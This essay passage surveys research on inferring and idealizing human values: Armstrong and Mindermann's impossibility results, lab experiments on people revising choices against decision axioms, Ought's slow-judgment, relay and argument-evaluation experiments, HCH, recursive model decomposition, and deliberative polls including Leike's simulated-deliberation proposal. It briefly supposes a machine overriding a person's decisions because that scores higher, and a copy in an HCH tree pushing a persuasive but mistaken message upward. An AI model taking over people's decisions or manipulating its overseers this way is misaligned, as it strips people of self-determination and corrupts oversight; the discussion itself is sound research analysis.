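Those numbers are invented, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible accounts are more complicated. Their evidence is that biases are full of detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account would have to specify how strong such effects are for every bias. The comparison also depends on the programming language, since in a contrived language the sensible account could be the shortest.

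The reversed account at the bottom of the table is harder to rule out. It differs from the sensible one by two minus signs, so it is about equally simple in any ordinary language. Even if the conjecture is wrong, we can't use simplicity to tell a person's values from their exact opposite.

This matters a great deal to a scheme that corrects errors. If Alice values doing whatever she does, there is nothing to correct, but a machine that adopts the reversed account will "correct" her by steering her away from the café. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a machine in this position does, some reward function that fits its observations would make its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

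### An assumption from outside the data

People constantly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and their judgments often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about likely values and reasonable behaviour that nobody could learn from observation alone.

The program that watched Alice has such assumptions too. For example, its noise setting α cannot be negative. If it could, reversing the signs of α and all of Alice's values would leave α × expected value unchanged, and the program could not distinguish her tastes from their opposites. It also assumes that impatience distorts a person's values, which contradicts the story about the diet.

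A mild assumption, such as that people get what they want more often than chance, would rule out the reversed account but would not decide between temptation and shame. Idealized-value proposals most need a decision in cases like that, where two parts of a person disagree, as Fred's did over killing Steve.

Looking inside the person might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a different Alice, who is playing poker with Bob. She has a full house, and he can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She stays in the hand. She may want his money and believe the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe his confidence means he has the better hand. For this hand the two goals are opposites. If we could read the program in her head, we could see whether she stays in when she expects to win or when she expects to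 lose. But we would have to know that a quantity labelled "chance of winning" stands for that. The same problem arises when MetaEthical.AI searches a brain for beliefs and desires, and Ku's principle of charity serves as its normative assumption.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the person is still learning to get what they want. In one version, the person's average loss from imperfect choices shrinks towards zero over time. In the other, their behaviour approaches the best possible behaviour, apart from some random noise. The paper proves guarantees for some methods of inference and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. The assumption is more plausible for driving than for smoking, since smokers do not generally choose better with practice. The person's reward function also stays the same, so they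 may gain skill but not new values.

Even a correct inference could be dangerous, because a machine that has inferred an imperfect person's values can score higher by taking over the person's decisions than by letting the person decide. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism does not yet capture self-determination. For example, Alice might prefer to hear that she tends to give in to doughnuts and then decide for herself.

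### Letting people judge their own mistakes

Economists call the basic principles of rational choice "axioms". Transitivity, for example, requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. People often violate the axioms in experiments, but a violation is a mistake by the person's own standards only if they want to follow the axiom.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Participants first decided which of six axioms they wanted used to make choices for them. They then answered 33 questions about lotteries, including many questions known to provoke violations of the axioms. Finally, they saw each conflict between an axiom they had accepted and their choices. They could change the choices, give up the axiom, do both or leave everything as it was. Any of these decisions, original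 or revised, could determine how much money they received.

One possible conflict involved three lotteries: black (a 20% chance of $10), grey (a 40% chance of $6) and white (a 20% chance of $7). A participant might choose black when all three are available, but grey when white is removed. White is clearly worse than black and may make black look good by comparison. The independence of irrelevant alternatives axiom requires a participant who chooses black from all three to choose it again when white is removed.

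On average, about 85% of participants accepted each axiom, but accepting an axiom evidently did not help people follow it. Those who had accepted an axiom violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also measured the pressure to agree with whatever an experimenter presents by offering the opposite of each axiom, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". Only about 10% accepted these. A later online experiment with 500 people tested just independence, the axiom that someone who prefers lottery A to lottery B should still prefer A when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery.

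| Response to a conflict | Six axioms, laboratory | Their opposites, laboratory | Independence, online | Its opposite, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% | 31% | 31% |
| Gave up the rule | 13% | 35% | 24% | 22% |
| Left the conflict | 37% | 33% | 40% | 41% |
| Other changes | 3% | 11% | 5% | 6% |

The laboratory results are good evidence that participants were not just obeying rules. When they resolved a conflict with an axiom, they sided with the axiom 79% of the time, but they sided with the opposite rule only 36% of the time when the conflict was with that rule. Fatigue may explain why they left some conflicts unresolved. In a version with more conflicts to review, participants left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved and 65% of their last.

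Online, however, people who had accepted the absurd rule were as likely to change their choices to fit it as people who had accepted the real axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that online participants pay less attention, which is plausible. But people with low scores on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to change their choices to fit independence (36%) than to give it up (17%), while those with high scores were about equally likely to do either. If revision toward the axiom always came from clearer thinking, we would expect high scorers to favor it more than low scorers.

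The results also varied between axioms. Participants changed their choices in 78% of conflicts with independence of irrelevant alternatives, but in only 34% of conflicts with the independence axiom. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026), which reproduces and replicates the study, therefore focuses on differences between axioms.

### Retirement plans, twice over

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) connect their experiment to philosophers' ideal-adviser theories. They assume that people's reconsidered choices are closer to what they would prefer after full deliberation and without errors of reasoning. 596 Cornell University students chose between hypothetical retirement investments, and 237 of them returned two to four weeks later for a second session.

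Benjamin and colleagues presented the same choice in different forms and pointed out when the answers differed, without stating the axioms. For instance, an investment plan might offer a 50% chance of a second gamble, which pays $225,000 or $108,000 a year with equal probability. Another screen would combine the steps and show a 25% chance of $225,000. Students who attended both sessions chose inconsistently between these two forms 26.1% of the time at first and 8.9% by the end.

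Across all the forms, the same students resolved 46.0% of the inconsistencies they saw. The overall rate of inconsistency fell from 22.4% to 8.4%, and the rate of circular preferences from 38.1% to 5.3%. The median student had six inconsistencies at the start, two at the end of the first session and one at the end of the second. Some inconsistencies returned between the sessions.

When students changed a choice, they more often moved to the riskier option. A statistical model suggests that their underlying attitude to risk stayed the same while the variance of their random errors fell by about 70%. On this interpretation, most of them favoured the riskier plans all along and had sometimes chosen a safe one by mistake. The conclusion depends on the model, which assumes that everybody's true preferences follow a standard formula.

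Reconsideration did not reduce violations of one axiom, which were at 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. The axiom requires people to choose the same way between $150,000 a year for certain and a gamble on $225,000 or $108,000, whether or not they are also deciding on an earlier step at which they could have taken $100,000 for certain. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that some people really do care about the option they gave up. But the theory they tested predicted that such people would take more risks, and about as many students shifted toward taking fewer.

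### Conviction or tidiness

Students might have revised their answers only because the experimenters seemed to want consistency. As a control, Benjamin and colleagues asked them to reconsider pairs of choices that were already consistent, and the students changed only 1.9% of these. This shows that people don't change an answer just because someone asks about it. But someone who wanted to look consistent would also leave a consistent pair alone, so the control doesn't show whether students revised their answers out of conviction or to look consistent.

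The second session provides better evidence. Between sessions, 68.1% of the students' initial choices matched, compared with 72.2% of their final choices. Students who only wanted to tidy up their answers would have had no reason to tidy them in the same direction both times. The increase is small, though, and more than a quarter of the final choices still differed. (Most students saw different sums of money in the two sessions. For those who saw the same sums, agreement rose from 72.5% to 77.7%.)

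The students' own explanations are also ambiguous. In 45.7% of cases they said they had made a mistake the first time, and in 38.4% they said answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the axioms. The difference matters for an idealized-value proposal, because correcting a mistake recovers a preference the person already had, while other questions might have changed what the person wanted in a different way.

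Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck had made the axioms look too attractive by presenting them beside absurd rules and by giving participants no reason to reject them. In their version, with 237 participants in Bonn, there were no absurd rules. The lotteries also showed what a participant would have won by choosing differently, as in this example:

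| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but lottery 1 offers a 42% chance of €9 and lottery 2 only 38%. One of the axioms therefore requires people to choose lottery 1. But anyone who chooses it has a 20% chance of winning nothing when lottery 2 would have paid €30. Someone who hates regret may have a sensible reason to choose lottery 2.

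For each axiom, participants reviewed all their relevant choices together, whether or not they had violated it. About a quarter of the 948 combinations of participant and axiom were clear cases of either a mistake or an intentional violation. Of these, 30% were mistakes, where participants corrected their choices and endorsed the axiom, and 70% were intentional, where they kept violating the axiom and did not endorse it. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for three of the four axioms.

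This seems to contradict Nielsen and Rehbeck, but the two studies count different people. In the earlier experiment, only participants who had already accepted an axiom could have a conflict with it, which favours the axioms. In the Bonn study, a participant who never understood an axiom, declined it and changed nothing would count as violating it intentionally, which favours the opposite conclusion. Differences in how the lotteries and axioms appeared on the screen may explain the rest of the disagreement. It is too early to say what share of violations in general are mistakes.

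### Who decides what counts as an error

In the grid world, the modeller alone decides what counts as an error. Alice has no say in whether her taste for doughnuts is a preference or a weakness. In the experiments, participants can reject an axiom, but the experimenter still decides which axioms they consider, which of their choices appear side by side, and whether they are shown a reason to disagree. The results from Ohio and Bonn suggest that these decisions matter a good deal. In a 1974 experiment, Slovic and Tversky gave participants arguments for and against the independence axiom, and the participants found the argument against it more convincing.

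Armstrong and Mindermann warn against simply adopting people's judgments of their own rationality, since these vary between cultures and can change even with the order of the questions. Comparing the two Cornell sessions gives a rough measure of how stable such judgments are, but only over a few weeks and for one kind of decision.

Each approach can also find errors that the other misses. People can't report that a belief is false while they still hold it, so someone else has to notice that the noodle shop is closed. The experiments on axioms correct only conflicts among choices, and only those simple enough to fit on a screen. But a participant can reject an explanation that fits all the data, while no amount of observing Alice's choices could rule out such an explanation.

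A program could therefore propose explanations and ask Alice to choose between them. If she said that the doughnuts were a temptation and the diet was her own idea, that might break the tie between the two explanations. But she might answer differently at home and at the door of the doughnut shop, and the designer would have to decide which answer to use.

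## Human experiments with slow judgments and divided reasoning

If Alice's answer depends on where she is asked, most idealized-value proposals would use the answer she would give after much more thought than she has time for. Between 2017 and 2020, Ought, a research organisation that studied how machine learning could support deliberation, tried two ways of approximating such an answer. With researchers at Oxford, it collected people's quick and slow answers to the same questions and tested whether a program could predict the slow ones. It also divided hard problems among many people, each of whom worked for only a few minutes.

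### Predicting what someone would think with more time

A student might like a video lecture after 30 seconds, then spend five hours checking its sources and find it full of errors. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) call the first reaction a fast judgment and the conclusion after checking a slow judgment. Clicks and likes mostly record fast judgments, so a program trained on them learns to recommend what people like at first glance. Slow judgments would be better training data, but at five hours each, millions of them would be impractical to collect. Evans and colleagues proposed training a program on many fast judgments and a few slow ones.

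The experiment used two kinds of question. In the estimation task, people judged how likely it was that one quantity was smaller than another, for instance that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. In the fact-checking task, they judged how likely it was that a politician's statement was true. Each person answered the same question three times, with more time to think before each answer.

| | Estimation | Fact-checking |
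|---|---|---|
| Time for the fast judgment | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for the medium judgment | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Extra time for the slow judgment | 180 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Online research | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Judgments | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| People | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |

In all, more than 800 people took part. Most were volunteers who wanted to get better at estimating probabilities.

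The program's task was to predict slow judgments that Evans and colleagues had held back. Its score was the mean squared error, the average of

(the person's slow judgment − the program's prediction)²

If Ann ends up 90% sure that a statement is true and the program predicts 70%, the squared error is 0.2² = 0.04. The score doesn't depend on whether the statement is true, so if Ann reflects for eight minutes and reaches the wrong conclusion, the program should predict that conclusion. This is the right kind of target for an idealized-value proposal, which also requires predicting where a particular person's thinking would lead.

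| Method | Error in estimation | Error in fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Always predict the true answer with certainty | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| Best method, trained with all the remaining slow judgments | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best method, trained with about 3% of them | 0.112 | 0.127 |

Taking square roots converts these errors to percentage points. Predicting 50% every time missed people's slow judgments by about 37 points in both tasks, while the best method missed by about 31 points in estimation and 35 in fact-checking. Most of this small advantage remained when the program had few slow judgments to learn from, so fast judgments were a fairly good substitute for the missing slow ones.

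A method that was given every true answer and predicted it with certainty did worse than always predicting 50%. People are often unsure or wrong after a few minutes, so knowing the facts isn't enough to predict what someone will conclude. When the method instead predicted the average probability that people gave to true or false statements, its error fell to about 0.11 in both tasks.

The best method overall pooled everyone's answers to a question without using the question's wording or the identity of the person answering. Evans and colleagues also hid 80% of the fast judgments that corresponded to a slow judgment in the test. The program was therefore mostly using other people's conclusions to predict one person's. That is reasonable for estimating the weight of a whale, but a program that used this method to work out whether Fred, on reflection, would want Steve dead would replace Fred's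 volition with public opinion.

### Why the dataset disappointed its makers

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset had serious limitations and was unlikely to be a good test of the idea. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had hoped. Some "slow" judgments took less than 30 seconds because participants could stop early. A few extra minutes also don't help much with a question that someone either knows how to approach or doesn't.

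They had expected people to differ in useful ways, for example some knowing more about science and others about sport. But the median participant answered only five questions in each task, and the data could not rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were equally skilled. There were also too few questions for the programs to learn how to tell from the wording which ones people would find hard. Many answers were close to 50% or to complete certainty, which left little to predict.

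The modest results are therefore weak evidence about whether slow judgments are predictable. A better dataset might have allowed much better predictions, or it might have shown that people's conclusions after long thought are even harder to predict than those after eight minutes, since differences between people have more time to affect the result.

Both tasks also had factual answers, while idealized-value proposals are about values. Evans and colleagues point out that the prediction task doesn't require an answer key, because the target is the person's own slow judgment. They started a third task in which researchers rated machine-learning papers by answering "How useful is this paper for your research?" That would have been closer to a test with values, but too few volunteers took part to produce a result.

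Ought's project page for *Predicting Slow Judgments* lists the data-collection app as discontinued. The public repository of the same name still contains the data, the models and a script for generating new estimation questions, so anyone could repeat the test with a current language model. Nobody seems to have published a repeat.

The nearest successor is *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), in which language models predicted the verdicts of PolitiFact, the fact-checking organisation that also supplied the statements and answers in 2018. The models could answer that they did not have enough information. In the study, even models that could reason at length and search the web needed curated context to be reliable. Evans and colleagues had suggested treating a professional fact-checker's verdict as an especially slow judgment. On that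 view, the models were predicting very slow judgments, but those of an institution rather than those one person would reach after starting from a quick guess.

More time may also change a judgment without improving it. Suppose a park bans dogs and a blind visitor brings a guide dog. Many people's first reaction might be that she did nothing wrong. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes research in which people who had to wait before answering kept closer to the literal text of a rule. One explanation is that the delay lets them suppress an immediate moral response. If so, anyone who always trusts the slower judgment is assuming that the moral response was the error. The same study compares language models' verdicts at low and high reasoning effort, which is an easy way to vary thinking time. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*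 (2026), a framework for simulating group discussions, similarly uses the number of words and word fragments a model produces while reasoning as a rough measure of how long it thinks.

### A person who consults copies of themselves

Researchers can collect slow judgments only from thinking that people can finish, not the judgments people would reach after forty years. Paul Christiano suggested a different way to define a judgment that would take that long. Ku and Leake both tried to improve on his idea of simulating centuries of reflection.

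In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Pace quotes Christiano's description of Hugh, who has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine himself. In effect, Hugh can consult copies of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the name contains itself, as the arrangement does. Christiano thought HCH was the best available way to specify a person's enlightened judgment precisely, though he saw plenty of problems with it.

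Suppose someone asks Hugh whether a city should ban cars from its centre. He might ask one copy of himself what would happen to the shops, another what would happen to the air, and a third how to weigh a shopkeeper's losses against a child's asthma. The third copy might ask others how certain the losses are and whether the city could compensate for them. Copies with easy questions answer directly, and the rest combine the answers they receive. Hugh's answer draws on all this work, although he has read only three short replies.

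The total amount of thought grows quickly as levels are added. If each copy works for ten minutes and consults two others, a tree with 20 levels below Hugh contains 2^21 − 1 = 2,097,151 people, including Hugh, and about 40 years of thinking. Each is still an ordinary person who has worked for ten minutes. QACI's chained intervals have the same appeal, but they arrange the work in a line instead of a tree.

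A real system would use models trained to imitate Hugh. Developers could first train a model to predict the answers Hugh gives when he works alone, then train another to predict the answers he gives with the first model's help, and so on. A commenter on Christiano's post notes that every stage requires another round of training, so the complete version would take infinitely many rounds. Ought saw the study of slow judgments as practice for this training, because at each stage a fast program has to predict the result of a slower process.

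HCH also assumes that a person's small pieces of work can add up to something much better than the person could do in one sitting. This is the hypothesis of factored cognition, which means solving hard problems by dividing them into small parts for people or models who see little of the whole. Researchers can test it without AI by giving the parts to volunteers. Such a test does not check whether a model would imitate Hugh accurately or whether Hugh's judgment deserves to be followed. It also uses different people instead of copies of one person.

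### Ten minutes each

Ought built an app called Mosaic for tree-shaped experiments, and groups of seven to ten people used it in seven one-hour sessions. Most sessions used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, and usually gave each participant 90 seconds per piece of work. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, roughly twelve times as long. The groups solved only a few questions in the time available. Ought was confident that participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice, and judged factored cognition to be "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

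From September to November 2018, Ought also ran a simpler experiment called Relay. Programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that need both mathematics and code. One puzzle is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each programmer had ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen the puzzle.

By the time of Ought's progress report, 98 people had signed up and spent about 47 hours in total making 281 attempts on 40 puzzles. They solved four of the puzzles. The final totals were 103 players, 48 hours and still four solutions.

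A player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes for one of these puzzles, so Relay was probably much less efficient, but Ought didn't give the same puzzles to a comparison group. The 281 attempts averaged about seven per puzzle, or 70 minutes of work, so many puzzles received no more time than one person might have needed. Ten per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how many puzzles a relay could eventually solve. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone, which makes it harder to attribute the failures to the division of work.

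The individual puzzles are more informative than the total. On one, 41 players worked in turn for nearly seven hours in total without solving it. An early player had written a line of code that mishandled the first digit of a number, and no later player found the mistake in their ten minutes. Another puzzle had ten pages of notes, which could take a player's whole turn to read. Players did better when the previous player had left a small, self-contained task. One player, for instance, wrote a fast test for prime numbers without having to understand the rest of the problem.

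Relay resembles QACI more than HCH, because every player inherits the whole problem from the previous one. In HCH, Hugh would give a copy of himself only the question about prime numbers. The copy wouldn't have to read ten pages, but it also couldn't notice that Hugh had asked the wrong question.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), by William Saunders and colleagues, describes a later experiment in which Ought made the parts much smaller. An expert read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of smaller claims, each supported by short quotations from the review. Another expert added quotations that counted against the argument. The judges, who had not read the review, each saw a single step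 and estimated how likely it was to hold.

An argument passed only if every step passed. At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their estimates by choosing a percentile and a threshold. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, for example, a step passes if the estimate a quarter of the way up from the lowest is above 50%.

The analysis used 2,722 judgments. For each kind of argument, Ought looked for the rule that accepted as many true claims as possible, provided that more than 80% of the claims it accepted were true.

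| What the judges worked with | Correct overall | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 100% (only two accepted) | 8% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 82% | 36% |
| The claim, smaller claims and quotations, in separate steps | 69% | 91% | 42% |

The divided arguments evidently carried some information. Without any argument, judges gave true and false claims the same median probability of 50%, and when they had to choose, they were right about 20 of 51. But 69% is only 34 of 49 arguments, and chance could move that figure by about 13 points in either direction. Ought also chose the rules after seeing the results, which makes the figure look better than it should. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, accuracy for the longest arguments was 59%, and with the median and a threshold of 75% it was 55%. The experiment also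 did not establish that dividing an argument into more steps helped, since 65% and 69% are too close to tell apart.

Judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, including those that the experts considered false. This is why the best rule for the longest arguments relied almost entirely on the most sceptical judge.

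Better judges would have removed some of the errors, but others came from dividing the review. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which made them sound like teenagers. A reader of the whole review could tell that they were immature adults; one had graduated from college, for example. But the evidence was scattered across a page, and no quotation of 200 characters could convey it. In another review, one paragraph was positive as a whole, though no single sentence in it revealed much about the film's quality.

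Values may often depend on context in this way. Whether a remark was cruel or a life went well can depend on many small facts that mean little one at a time. Larger trees could carry more of these facts, as Ought suggests, but someone still has to notice which are relevant.

Arguments did not help much in some related experiments either. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), people who could see only part of a text read arguments for two competing answers, followed by counter-arguments. They did no better than people without the arguments, and an earlier experiment without the counter-arguments had found the same. These readers saw the whole debate, so poor results are not limited to arguments that judges see one step at a time.

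### Does failure with a few people count against a scheme with millions?

A tree of two million copies of Hugh is very different from a group of 41 programmers, and people who discussed these experiments online disagreed about how much the results matter for HCH.

One critic said that HCH looks like an infinite bureaucracy and that the relay failed just as anyone who had worked in a company would expect. Another described teams of ten engineers who constantly had to explain their work to one another, because the best solution to a problem with a laser might be to change an algorithm. This critic said the project would collapse if a manager replaced them with a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time. Critics also point out that using HCH for everything requires nearly every problem to be divisible, and that a single important part that can't be divided could spoil the whole answer.

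Supporters reply that HCH would avoid many problems of real organisations. Copies of one person have no reason to compete for promotion. Designers could spend years perfecting working methods and then give them to every copy without extra work, while most relay players were improvising. And if each copy consults two others, a tree with 100 levels has about 10^30 members, so it could use strategies that no human organisation has enough people to carry out.

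The appeal to size is the weakest of these replies. Organisations usually coordinate less well as they grow, and almost any failed scheme could be defended by supposing that the trend reverses at some enormous size. Size also creates a new danger, even if every copy means well. Suppose a copy deep in the tree ignores its question and writes back that Hugh urgently needs to hear something else, with a gripping but mistaken argument. Its superior may pass the message on because it is gripping. If one copy in a billion wrote such a message, a tree of 10^30 copies would produce about 10^21 of them, and the most persuasive would be passed furthest up the tree.

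Supporters have a stronger argument when they say that the relay's failure surprised nobody. Before anyone had played, one supporter predicted that a certain puzzle would take more than 50 times as long in ten-minute turns as it would take one person. Ought also deliberately chose hard tasks, because success would have been useful evidence for the safety of such a system. Suppose that critics gave the relay a 95% chance of failing and supporters gave it 80%. Someone who initially thought both sides equally likely to be right should, after seeing the relay fail, give the critics a probability of only 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%.

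Some of the problems that made the small versions fail would also affect the full version, and others would not. Inexperience, differences in skill and mistrust of strangers' code would be absent from HCH or easy to reduce. But short turns and the loss of context when one person hands work to another are essential parts of it. The 41-player bug is an intermediate case, because a large tree could assign thousands of copies to check each line, but somebody would first have to divide the checking into parts that reveal the bug.

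Copies of Hugh in HCH would agree with each other, unlike Ought's judges, but they would also share the same mistakes. Ought could reject a weak step because one sceptic among several judges had noticed the gap. If Hugh were credulous, a thousand copies of him would include no sceptic, unless he learned to ask some of them to argue the other side.

### Language models as the workers

Language models have since made it possible to divide reasoning into far more steps than volunteers could manage. By 2022, Ought itself was using models to break questions about medical trials into small parts and answer them.

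Dividing up reasoning can almost certainly work in principle. Ought had already built a question-answering program called Affable that learned from its users' earlier steps. After one of its engineers worked through two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal language that can express any computation, Affable could evaluate every other expression by itself. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that any computable problem can be divided recursively, so that each call to a model needs exponentially less text in view than a single continuous run would. The proof applies to problems with a definite procedure for solving them, so it covers "what would Hugh think after forty years?" only if someone can state such a procedure.

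Dividing the work can also help. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a model stores a long text outside its working memory, writes code to search it and calls copies of itself to work on selected parts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a small model, GPT-5-mini, used this way outperformed the larger GPT-5 working in a single pass on difficult tests with long texts, and cost less per question. This is almost the reverse of the relay's result. Models lose accuracy as a text gets longer, so for them the benefit of a shorter task can outweigh the drawbacks of splitting the work.

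*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest run so far. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone had failed after a few hundred moves at most.

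Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning. Each call saw only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The system discarded answers that were overlong or badly formatted, and asked again until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is just one competing wrong answer, the right one wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

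1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

The model made roughly one error in a thousand moves, so without voting we would expect about a thousand errors in the whole run. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance that a wrong move wins to about one in a billion, and the chance of any error in the run to about 0.1%. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

Meyerson and colleagues' result is strong evidence that a long chain of small steps need not break down. The 41-player relay failed because of one bad line of code, and voting on each step can catch that kind of error. But Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the division into steps, and the relay players found deciding how to divide the work the hardest part.

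Voting also helps only if the right answer is the most likely one. If p is 0.45, the right answer wins 35% of the time with a required lead of three votes and only 12% with a lead of ten, so more voting makes the result worse. Ought's judges faced this problem whenever most of them believed a false step. Errors must be reasonably independent too. Even in a puzzle with simple rules, one move took 18 rounds of voting because the model kept making mistakes there.

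*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its mathematical account covers tasks like the Towers of Hanoi, where the system can check each small step separately, but not debates, where a message can be confident and persuasive but wrong.

Experiments in which language models evaluate arguments have produced results much closer to Ought's. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), four models judged claims for which the evidence conflicted. They could answer "conflicting", but often declared the claim supported or refuted. The researchers then had each model list the evidence on both sides in one call and give its verdict in another. This corrected 24 of 44, 20 of 45, 30 of 72 and 14 of 32 of the earlier mistakes, or slightly under half overall. Some of the improvement was not real. In one comparison, listing the evidence removed 17 unjustified one-sided verdicts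 but added 11 unjustified verdicts of "conflicting", because the judge had become more willing to give that answer without getting better at recognizing when the evidence conflicted.

None of these systems divided a question about what someone should value, though they could, since a model can generate a question about how to weigh a shopkeeper's losses against a child's asthma as easily as one about where to move a disk. But the rules of the puzzle determine which move is right, while the only check on an answer about the shopkeeper and the child may be what Hugh himself would say. If most copies of Hugh share a prejudice, a vote among them will confirm it, and adding more copies will make that result more certain.

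## Deliberation by citizens and by language models

Copies of Hugh can draw only on Hugh's experience, whereas people with different lives can tell each other things the others don't know. Political scientists have organised discussions of this kind for decades. A few days of discussion fall far short of what CEV requires, but the participants are real people, and researchers can measure how their opinions change.

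### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll surveys a representative group before and after balanced information and moderated discussion. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and resources to consider it more deeply. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, describe the usual procedure:

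1. The organisers draw a random sample of citizens and ask for their opinions on a set of policies.
2. The participants receive briefing materials that the organisers have vetted for balance.
3. They discuss the policies in small groups and put questions to experts who disagree with one another.
4. They answer the same questions again.

The first survey supplies the starting values, the briefing and discussion are the idealizing operation, and the second survey is the output. Organisers have no known correct answer to compare the output with, but they can at least check whether participants learned anything. Earlier studies found that they did, and that average opinions often changed substantially.

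In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt the construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports the results at three stages. Among panel members who chose a side, 57.0% wanted to resume construction at the start, 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after three days of deliberation. The panel recommended resuming construction.

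These averages may hide a lot of movement. People who switch in opposite directions cancel each other out, and the percentages exclude anyone who was undecided. If 100 undecided people had made up their minds and split 59 to 41, the figure would hardly have changed. Still, the exercise did show which side informed Koreans would favour, and most people with an opinion already favoured that side.

A deliberative poll gives its participants an equal say and time to think, but leaves almost everyone else out. It is also expensive, so it is impractical for a machine that faces millions of questions about values.

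### Leike's proposal to simulate the public

In March 2023, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, suggested training language models to imitate such deliberations. His post *A proposal for importing society's values* is subtitled "Building towards Coherent Extrapolated Volition with language models". Leike was concerned with decisions that a company must make for all its users, such as what a chatbot should say about abortion. At the time, companies mostly made these decisions themselves.

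The proposal has four steps:

1. Collect questions on which reasonable people with the same information might disagree because they care about different things.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions, and record them. AI assistants look up facts and explain the issues, so that the people can concentrate on values. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape their views.
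3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given that person's description of their background.
4. For a new question, have copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate, then combine their conclusions through a compromise or a vote.

Leike imagines a button beside each of a chatbot's answers that would let a user contest the answer by starting a simulated deliberation, which the user could read or join. If the simulated group disagreed with the chatbot, the case could go to human reviewers and perhaps into the chatbot's training. Leike estimated that a real panel costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a dollar's worth of computing in 2023 could simulate a deliberation lasting dozens of hours.

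He considers three ways to test the imitation. The standard training score would mostly reward predicting people's exact words, which matter little here. The participants could rate how well the model represents them. The best but most expensive test would compare the decisions of simulated groups with those of real ones. This requires the backgrounds of real people who can be asked to deliberate. The model can also simulate invented people, but nobody can check what they would have decided.

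The proposal falls well short of CEV. Leike writes that a full version would have to simulate intellectual and moral progress, with people who revise their views over time. He also sees a difficulty with making the simulated people smarter, because education and critical thinking tend to change people's values as well as their competence. A designer trying to improve only the quality of the deliberation might accidentally change its conclusions.

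### Evidence without authority

The main criticism of simulated deliberation is that it could reproduce the result of real deliberation without the participation that gives the result its authority. Leike raises this criticism himself. Most people would have no part in the process, which would depend on technology they don't understand. If a decision turned out badly, they could read the simulated debate but would have no human decision-maker to hold responsible.

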